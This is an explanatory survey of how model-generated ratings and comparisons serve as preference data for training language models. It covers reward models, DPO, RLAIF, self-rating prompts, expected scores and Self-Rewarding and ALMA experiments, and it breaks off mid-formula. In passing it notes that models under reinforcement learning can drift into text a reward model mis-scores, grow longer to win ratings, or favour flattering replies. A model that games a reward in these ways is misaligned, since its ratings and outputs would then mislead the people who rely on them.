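# Model-generated ratings and comparisons as preference data

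## How preference data are made and used

Preference data are records of which of two or more responses to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of language models use them late in training. A model first learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and at that point it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Fine-tuning on example answers trains it to reply. Developers then use preference data to adjust qualities that examples convey poorly, such as tone, caution, how much to explain, and when to refuse. People used to supply almost all of these judgements, but language models now supply many of them by scoring responses or choosing between them. Researchers call a language model in that role a judge.

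Most training methods use training pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer won the comparison, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected one.

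Calling a response in a preference pair "chosen" means only that it was judged better than the other. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the pair if the label is sound.

Developers also pay people to write ideal answers, but these are expensive, and for politeness, tone or creativity there is often no single correct answer. Liu and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. Lambert claims that models, too, can tell good answers from bad more easily than they can write good ones. He offers this as an intuition and cites no measurement for it, though using models as judges depends heavily on it. A pair also includes a response to avoid, which an example answer does not.

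### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented example. The prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", and a judge has rated four responses on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Response | Content | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blot the stain, then use cold water and a little mild detergent | 8 |
| B | The same advice as a numbered list | 8 |
| C | Blot the stain and call a professional cleaner | 7 |
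| D | The advice in A, with a warning to test the detergent on a hidden corner first | 9 |

Four responses make six possible pairs. D is rated above A, B and C, and A and B are each rated above C, which gives five training pairs. A and B have the same rating, so they don't form a training pair, since neither can be the chosen response.

### Ratings and comparisons

The scores in the table are ratings. A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, and the judge usually sees only that response. In a comparison, the judge reads two responses together and decides which is better. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, calls these pointwise and pairwise, and uses listwise for more than two responses at once. It classifies the output separately, as a score, a ranking or a selection. This is useful because a judge that reads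 all four carpet answers side by side may still return four scores.

A number in the record may represent a comparison rather than a rating. Lambert describes a common form on which human annotators record an integer on a five-step scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight steps instead, which left no middle option for a tie. In those projects, as in others, developers then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which side the annotator preferred.

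Rating responses takes fewer judgements than comparing them in pairs. Four responses need four ratings but six comparisons to cover every pair, and eight responses need 8 ratings but 28 comparisons. But ratings made one at a time have to be consistent with each other. An 8 for A and a 9 for D give the right order only if the judge applied the same standard both times.

### Who writes the responses and who judges them

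A developer collecting preference data decides independently where the responses come from and who judges them, though accounts of "AI feedback" often conflate the two decisions. The responses can all be samples from a single model, which gives varied answers to one prompt because it picks each token partly at random, or they can come from a response pool, a set of models whose responses to the same prompt are compared. The judge can be a person, a larger model, or the model that wrote the responses. A person could score responses A, B, C and D whether one model or four wrote them. If one model both wrote and scored them, the scores are self-ratings, and a separate literature covers the prompts for eliciting these. If four models wrote them and GPT-4 scored them, the data come from a response pool with an outside judge.

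In an early study of AI feedback, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to judge which responses were less harmful. Another early study, Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three versions of the model, using feedback from judge models of different sizes.

| Case | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
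|---|---|---|
| PRISM example in Liu and colleagues | Several models | A person |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | The assistant in training | A separate pretrained model |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Often different models, from an existing dataset | PaLM 2 Large, much bigger than the model in training |
| Lee and colleagues, summaries, same-size judge | As above | PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the model in training |
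| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue with direct ratings | The model in training | The copy of that model from which training began |

Only the last row describes something close to a model grading its own work. In the same-size experiment, the judge was no larger than the model being trained, but it was tuned differently, and the summaries came from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues decline to call that experiment strict self-improvement.

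The source of the responses matters for training because models have recognisable writing habits. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, and he cites research that found such data better than popular datasets built from pools of other models. He also says that the need for such responses is "not well documented". The pooled datasets remain attractive because developers can download them ready-made.

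### From pairs to a trained model

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some link between "A beat B" and a quantity that it can adjust. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every response a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of each response is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a number called its reward, the probability becomes

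$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. A reward lead of 1 gives about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88, and a lead of 3 about 0.95.

The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. Rewards therefore differ from ratings, so D's one-point lead over A on the 10-point scale does not mean that D would win 73 per cent of comparisons. The model also assumes that a single reward per response can account for the verdicts. No set of rewards would fit a judge that reliably preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

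A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The conversion replaces the model's final layer with a small one that has a single output. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. After the reward model is trained, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model can start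 producing kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model supplied the labels.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the penalised objective just described. Its best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Read backwards, the equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities: $r$ equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry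 uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that awkward extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.
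- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ are as before.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen response twice as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one half as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket now equals 0.14 and the loss has fallen to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their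 tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

Neither loss includes the ratings. Once D and C become a training pair, their scores of 9 and 7 are discarded, and the pair has the same form as one made from D and A, with scores of 9 and 8. Ratings therefore affect training only through the choice of pairs, for which developers have tried several rules. Comparisons can preserve a little more information. Bai et al. and Lee et al. both trained reward models on the judge's probabilities, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, instead of only on which response won.

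### From human labels to model labels

Lambert traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a 2017 study in which people chose between short stretches of play by agents in Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and over the next three years to summarising, web-assisted question answering and following instructions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it named RLHF as the training method. People supplied the preferences in all of this work, typically tens of thousands of them.

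*Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced human labels for harm with a model's judgements. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each prompt designed to provoke harm. A separate model received the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities the separate model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label. The team produced 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both.

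Labels that gave probabilities worked much better than labels that only named the winner. When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme until the team limited every label to between 40 and 60 per cent.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the people who supplied the older human labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who judged the final assistants had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the changed instructions more than the switch from people to a model. Excessive training also led the assistant to add stock reassurances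 to its replies to hostile prompts.

In 2023 the practice of labeling preference data with models spread to large public datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models. Researchers used GPT-4 for the labels because it was strong enough to judge general quality as well as harm, and anyone could pay for access to it. Human preference data have not become public to the same degree. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and many new projects use no human labels.

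### The cost argument

Cost explains much of the use of model-generated labels. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt took 830 tokens and the judge's written reasoning took 61. They ran each comparison twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, to offset position bias. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this cost about 6 US cents. They based the human cost on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words, or 67 cents for a post and two summaries averaging 304 words in total. Human labels therefore cost a little over ten times as much as model labels. At those rates, labeling a set as large as the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would cost around 11,000 dollars with a model and 122,000 dollars with people.

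The estimate is rough and now out of date. It leaves out the training of annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge, and it uses GPT-4's price, although the experiments used PaLM 2. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a model label at under one cent, with the older GPT-4o as his example. A human label therefore costs at least a hundred times as much as a model label. Lambert describes a human data contract of about 500,000 dollars as small.

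Cheaper labels are useful only if they train a good model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those from a fine-tuned baseline 71 per cent of the time. A model trained on human labels was preferred to the baseline 73 per cent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lambert is more cautious about the general case. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels from the same model averages out its random errors but does not reduce its bias.

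## How a model is asked to rate its own responses

To collect a self-rating, a developer calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model answers a question. In the second, the developer gives it the question, the answer and scoring instructions, and asks for a number. The second call normally starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of having written the answer, and the published prompts described below don't include that information. The same prompts could be used to rate a response from any other model.

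### The parts of a rating prompt

A prompt for rating the four carpet-stain answers might contain these instructions, followed by the question and one of the answers.

| Part | Example wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an expert rater of household advice. |
| Criteria | Consider whether the advice is correct, safe for wool and easy to follow. |
| Scale | Give a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is useless and 10 is perfect. |
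| Reasoning | First explain your judgement in two sentences. |
| Output format | End with the word "Score:" and a whole number. |

The role assigned to a model can suggest how strictly it should grade. Lee and colleagues told PaLM 2 that it was an expert rater. *EvoRS* (2026), a study of reward systems for open-ended tasks, prompts the judge to act as a "severe but fair" grader.

A judge model can give one score for several criteria combined or score each criterion separately. For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a single score for helpfulness and honesty, where 1 meant useless and dishonest and 10 meant perfectly helpful and honest. They did not explain how to score a response that was useful but partly untrue, so the judge had to decide how to weigh the two qualities. In *EvoRS*, the judge receives a list of requirements and scores each one independently.

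Some developers describe only the two ends of the scale, while others describe every step. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) gave their human annotators a label for each of eleven scores, from 0 (unusable) to 10 (outstanding). The *EvoRS* scale runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into seven bands, each with a description, with rules meant to keep scores down. For example, a generic response should usually get no more than 0.65, and a score above 0.72 requires concrete evidence from the response.

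The numbers on the scale also affect the ratings, even if nothing else in the prompt changes. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer benchmark questions and then rate its own answers on thirteen scales. They converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the model's answers averaged 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across six benchmarks, 14.2 per cent of individual scores on the other scales differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. Changing the scale affected scores more on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

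Unfamiliar endpoints had the largest effect. A scale from 6 to 7 moved 16.0 per cent of scores by more than 10 points, while one from 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5 per cent. Nobody would use the second scale in practice, but the result suggests that the judge doesn't simply convert a fixed rating to whatever scale it is given. Preference data depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt, so a uniform shift would do no harm, but shifts that vary between responses can reverse that order or create ties.

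A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the score only if the model writes it first. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) fixes this order through the output format. The model grades its own answers by filling in a form with a reason of at most 300 characters, followed by the probability that the answer is correct. The study used these grades to estimate confidence, not to build preference data, but the same form would suit a rating.

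The judge gives its score in a fixed format so that a program can find it. Yasunaga and colleagues had the judge put its rating in double square brackets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a plain rating prompt as a baseline, which requires a structured record with a single entry, a whole number from 1 to 10. Both prompts show the format with a sample rating, 3 in the first and 8 in the second, and this sample might nudge the judge towards a particular number.

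### Direct RLAIF and the expected score

The reward model in Lee and colleagues' main experiments learned only from responses written before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the language model, its responses look less and less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Retraining the reward model from time to time would help, but it is slow.

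Direct RLAIF has no reward model. Instead, a judge model rates each new response during training, and the rating serves as the reward.

1. The judge receives the instructions, the Reddit post and the summary, followed by the word "SCORE:".
2. The developer reads off the probability that the judge gives to each score from 1 to 10 as its next output, instead of letting it print one.
3. The ten probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because the judge gives some probability to other text. The developer divides each by their sum.
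4. The developer multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. This gives the expected score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

5. The developer rescales $s$ to run from −1 to 1.

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $P(i \mid y, x)$ the judge's probability for score $i$.

Carpet answers A and B both received an 8 in the earlier example. Suppose the judge's probabilities were these:

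| Response | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely score | Expected score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.3 | 0.62 |

For B, the sum is 0.7 + 4.0 + 3.6 = 8.3. The last column assumes a linear rescaling, which gives $(s - 5.5)/4.5$. A judge that printed its most likely score would give both answers an 8. But B's expected score is higher, so a developer could make a training pair with B as the chosen response, and a model in reinforcement learning would receive a slightly higher reward for writing B.

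Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF on summaries and helpful dialogue, using the small PaLM 2 XS as the judge to limit computation. Human raters preferred the resulting responses to those of the supervised baseline 74 per cent of the time for summaries and 66 per cent for dialogue.

The same-size experiment described earlier also used PaLM 2 XS as the judge but trained a reward model on its comparisons. The summarization model trained with that reward model beat the baseline 68 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the direct version. Raters who saw summaries from the two summarization models side by side preferred the direct version 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that direct RLAIF benefits both from avoiding staleness and from skipping the step in which a reward model learns to imitate the judge. The experiment can't separate these causes from each other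 or from the switch from comparisons to ratings.

Some of the advantage came from length. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters may have favoured them for that. Lee and colleagues estimated what the preference rates would have been for summaries of equal length. The 74 per cent fell to 65, the 68 per cent to 59, and the 60 per cent to 56, so direct RLAIF still came out ahead.

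Only the dialogue experiment involved self-rating, because its judge and starting model were the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters). Lee and colleagues describe this as strict self-improvement. The judge stayed fixed while training changed the other copy, so after the first update the judge was rating responses from a slightly different model.

### Does the expected score carry real information?

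A small difference between two expected scores, such as 8.0 and 8.3, might be noise. To test this, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the accuracy of the expected score with that of the most likely score, on a scale from 1 to 9. They used four judge models and two datasets in which human annotators had marked the better of two responses. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across all their settings, which included comparisons as well as ratings.

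For ratings without written reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench, the larger of the two datasets, rose from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The pairs that tied on the most likely score are closest to the case of A and B. GPT-4o tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and the expected score picked the better response in 72 per cent of those. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35 per cent, and the expected score was right in 69 per cent of those. So when two expected scores differ slightly, the response with the higher one is usually better, but a developer who turns every such gap into a training pair will mislabel more than a quarter of them. The judges in this study rated responses from existing datasets, and a model's small preferences among its own responses could be less reliable.

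Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning before the score often lowers accuracy when the developer uses the expected score. Across single ratings and a related format in which the judge scores two responses together, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. For single ratings on RewardBench, reasoning first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.3 to 72.7 per cent, but GPT-4o's only from 88.0 to 87.4. Their explanation is that once the judge has written, for example, that an answer is clear and complete, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the expected score is almost identical to the printed one. Reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's ratings by more than half.

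When the developer used the most likely score instead, reasoning improved GPT-4o's result slightly, from 84.0 to 85.1 per cent. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length, so reasoning may affect newer judges differently.

### When a score takes more than one token

The formula for the expected score needs a probability for each possible score. The digits 1 to 9 are normally single tokens. The score "10" is also a single token for some models, but others split it into "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the next token covers both a rating of 1 and a rating of 10.

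Suppose a judge rates an excellent response, assigning a probability of 0.2 to a score of 8, 0.4 to 9 and 0.4 to 10. The expected score is 1.6 + 3.6 + 4.0 = 9.2. If the tokenizer splits "10" and the developer reads only the first token, the 0.4 for 10 is counted as 0.4 for 1, and the sum becomes 1.6 + 3.6 + 0.4 = 5.6. The error grows with the quality of the response, because only a very good response gets much probability for 10. Training on such scores would make the model less likely to produce its best responses.

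On a scale from 0 to 100, reading only the judge's first token gives the wrong score for almost every rating if that token is a single digit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a check on a judge built from Qwen2.5-72B, whose first token was nearly always a single digit. A coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8, and every response would have failed the study's minimum standard for coherence without any error message. The researchers caught this before scoring began and made the judge write out the complete number in a fixed format. This made the scores less fine-grained, because the judge mostly wrote round numbers.

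A scale that ends at 9, like the one Wang and colleagues used, avoids the difficulty. A developer can also calculate the probability of "10" by multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it. The probability of the score 1 is then the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability that the number ends there.

The score is harder to locate when the model also explains its reasoning. The explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts", and a program that reads probabilities at the wrong digit will return a meaningless score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, looks for the word "Score:" and takes the first digit after it. If the word is missing, the program takes the last valid digit. Commercial services also limit which probabilities are available. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them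 for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the study assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score not among them.

### The five-point prompt in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*

In direct RLAIF the judge never changes. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta and New York University, instead trained the judge along with the model it rated. A single Llama 2 70B model wrote responses, rated them and trained on the result. The improved model then repeated the process.

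They presented the scale as five points that a response earns one at a time:

- a first point if the response is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete;
- a second if it covers a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic elements in a useful way;
- a fourth if it reads as the work of an AI assistant and is direct, comprehensive and well organised;
- a fifth if it fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous.

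The judge then had to justify its total in up to 100 words and finish with "Score:" and the number. Although the points are meant to be additive, they resemble successive levels, since it is hard to imagine a response that earns the fifth and misses the second. Carpet answer C, which mostly refers the reader to a professional cleaner, might earn two or three points. A and B would probably earn four each, and D perhaps five.

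Yuan and colleagues compared this additive prompt with an earlier one that described its five levels in much the same way but had the judge pick one, as in a multiple-choice question. They gave both to a Llama 2 70B model that they had fine-tuned on 3,200 ordinary question-and-answer examples. With the additive prompt, the model put pairs of responses in the same order as human annotators 65.1 per cent of the time. With the multiple-choice prompt, it did so 26.6 per cent of the time, and its scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings. They believe the additive wording helped the model break the task into smaller questions. The gap is surprisingly large for prompts that share so much content, but it comes from one model with no training as a judge, and a stronger model might be much less sensitive to the wording.

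#### Teaching the model to judge

The model needed examples of good ratings, but no ready-made set existed. Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, includes human rankings of several responses to the same prompt, but no scores or justifications. Yuan and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write the missing scores and justifications, and kept only those where the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking.

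Too many of the remaining examples had a score of 4. A model trained on them could have learned to rate nearly every response 4, which would make its ratings useless for choosing between responses. The team therefore discarded some of these examples, which left 1,630 for training and 541 for testing.

A second series of models trained only on the ordinary examples, without this material. They often failed to follow the rating format, and when they did, they usually gave a score of 4. Since two responses with equal scores can't make a training pair, the first round produced only 541 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment. The models still improved, but far less than those in the main experiment.

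#### The loop and its results

For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses. It rated every response three times, with some randomness in the output, and the team averaged the three ratings. The average is a rougher estimate of the expected score. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.33, which can break a tie with a response that received 4 each time. Averaging also works when the model reasons before it scores, because each rating rests on a different justification. This method requires twelve written evaluations for every prompt.

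The highest-rated and lowest-rated responses formed a training pair, and the model learned from these pairs through DPO. The first iteration in the table below is the model after training on the ordinary and rating examples. The second and third iterations each followed a round of training on self-ratings.

| Measure | Before rating examples | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
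| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs in the same order as human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking identical to the human one | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Responses rated 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a model's win rate is the share of them on which GPT-4 prefers the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's. In early 2024 the third iteration had a win rate of 20.44 per cent, higher than those of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, though all of these models are now old.

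The average response also more than doubled in length between the first iteration and the third. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to be rated higher, so length may explain part of the rise. Human judgments broadly agreed with GPT-4's, with each iteration beating the fine-tuned baseline by more than the last. But the human evaluation covered only 50 prompts, and the researchers judged the responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one.

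Two rounds of training on its own ratings improved the model's judging only modestly, raising its agreement with people on pairs of responses by 3.0 points. Earlier training on rating examples filtered by human rankings had raised it by 13.6 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the 3.0-point gain to better instruction-following in general, since the new training data contained no rating tasks. The judge remained weak at the top of the scale, which is a concern because the method takes the highest-rated response as the one to imitate. When the third iteration gave a response a perfect 5, people had ranked that response first 43.2 per cent of the time. Each prompt in the test had about three responses, so a random pick would have succeeded a little over a third of the time.

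On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate for mathematical and logical questions did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent over the two rounds of self-rating. The mathematics score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, rose slightly from 3.05 to 3.50. Yuan and colleagues point out that the Open Assistant prompts contained few reasoning tasks, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. The rating prompt may also have contributed to the weak results in mathematics. It rewards relevance, coverage, organisation and expertise, but none of its five points depends explicitly on whether the answer is correct.

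Two papers from 2025 still use the five-point prompt. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* keeps it in a revised version of the training loop. *Instructions are all you need* uses it as a baseline for two 7-billion-parameter models and reports that a different reward gives better results on prompts with explicit constraints.

### Real-valued scores in ALMA

Later in 2024, Yasunaga and colleagues at Meta built on this work and replaced whole-number ratings with expected scores. Their system, ALMA, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no training as an assistant. It used 5,000 example answers and 4,000 human ratings, and the models generated the rest of the training data.

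The 4,000 ratings came from annotators who scored two responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Yasunaga and colleagues judged a scale from 1 to 5 too coarse and used 0 to 10. Even this scale was too coarse for their method, which sampled 200 responses to every prompt and kept the best. With only eleven possible scores, at least 19 of the 200 responses must share a score, and if most responses are good, many more will tie at 8 or 9. The expected score gives values such as 9.21, so the system can nearly always identify a single highest-scoring response.

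On RewardBench, ALMA's judge, fine-tuned on the 4,000 ratings, scored 0.669 with whole numbers and 0.846 with expected scores. This improvement of nearly 18 points is much larger than the four to nine points that Wang and colleagues later found on the same benchmark for ratings without written reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the treatment of ties, since Wang and colleagues gave half a point for each, which reduces the penalty for a coarse scale. Training ALMA's judge further on its own expected scores for 20,000 new responses raised its score to 0.863.

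The judge gave its score without any reasoning. Reasoning had made little difference in the team's fine-tuning experiments, and it makes expected scores harder to compute because the developer would have to sample several explanations and average over them.

ALMA is a looser case of self-rating than the two earlier designs. The responses came from the latest model and two early fine-tuned versions, and the judge was another fine-tuned copy of the same base model. After ten rounds of training on the selected responses, the final model won 22.8 per cent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, adjusted for length. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 8B, trained using millions of human annotations, won 22.9 per cent. A model judged both sets of comparisons, so people may not find the two models equally good.

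### Ranking responses by character

A developer can also have a model judge its responses against a particular trait instead of general quality. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this as part of the training of Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as a willingness to consider many perspectives while still disagreeing with views that seem mistaken. Claude then generated messages a person might send that were relevant to a trait. It wrote several responses to each message while shown the traits, then ranked the responses by how well they matched its character. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings.

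The criterion can change which response ranks highest. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A warm, polished reply that praises the plan might score well on a general helpfulness scale, but it should rank below a blunter reply if the trait being judged is telling people the truth even when it is unwelcome. Ranking also forces the model to separate responses that might otherwise have all received an 8.

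In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character at Anthropic, described the method as similar to constitutional AI but "without any human data". Anthropic notes that researchers still wrote and adjusted the traits by hand, and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour. Its account includes no ranking prompt or measurements, so it shows that a major developer used self-ranking in a released model, but not how well it worked.

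A later open project on character training, described in the newsletter Interconnects, skipped the ranking step. The researchers gave a separate model, GLM-4.5-Air, a written description of the desired personality and used its responses as the chosen responses. The rejected responses came from the base model without the description. This assumes that the description always improves the response, and no judge checks whether it did.

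## How a judge is asked to compare responses from several models

The self-rating prompts described above mostly show the judge one response at a time. When several models have answered the same question, a developer can instead put their answers in a single prompt and ask the judge for a verdict, a ranking or a set of scores. The developer mainly has to choose how many responses to include in each prompt and whether to ask for one overall judgement or several narrower ones.

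### Two responses and one verdict

A widely copied comparison prompt comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote it to evaluate finished chatbots, but a developer can label training data with the same wording. In paraphrase, the judge receives these instructions:

1. Act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better.
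2. Consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
3. Begin by comparing the two answers in a short explanation.
4. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.
5. Finish with a letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

Given carpet answers A and D, a judge would probably say that both recommend the same method but D is better because it adds a warning about testing the detergent. That verdict makes a training pair. Given A and B, which differ only in layout, the judge might well declare a tie, which yields no pair. The fourth instruction doesn't reliably prevent position bias, since judges often favour one position even when the prompt forbids it.

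In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared responses from a model before and after training, and could search the web for facts. It chose the better response based on factual accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. The trained model won 508 of the 999 comparisons and the original won the other 491, so every comparison produced a winner. That suits preference data, but when two responses are equally good, the label is close to random.

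#### Reading a probability instead of a verdict

Lee and colleagues used a shorter prompt for their main experiments. It opens with a description of the task. They tried two descriptions, one that did little more than ask which response was better and another that resembled the detailed guidelines given to human annotators. One or more worked examples can follow. The prompt ends with the text, the two candidate responses and an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=", which the judge is likely to complete with "1" or "2".

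As with the expected score, the developer reads the judge's probabilities instead of letting it print an answer. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the logarithms of the probabilities for "1" and "2". A softmax turns them into two numbers that sum to one:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1.$$

Suppose A is response 1 and D is response 2, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.27, "2" a probability of 0.63, and other text the remaining 0.10. Dividing the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.3 for A and 0.7 for D. The developer then swaps the responses and repeats the comparison. If the judge now gives D 0.9 and A 0.1, the averages are 0.8 for D and 0.2 for A. This pair of averages is called a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that D won.

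The difference affects how a reward model learns. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss for this pair is

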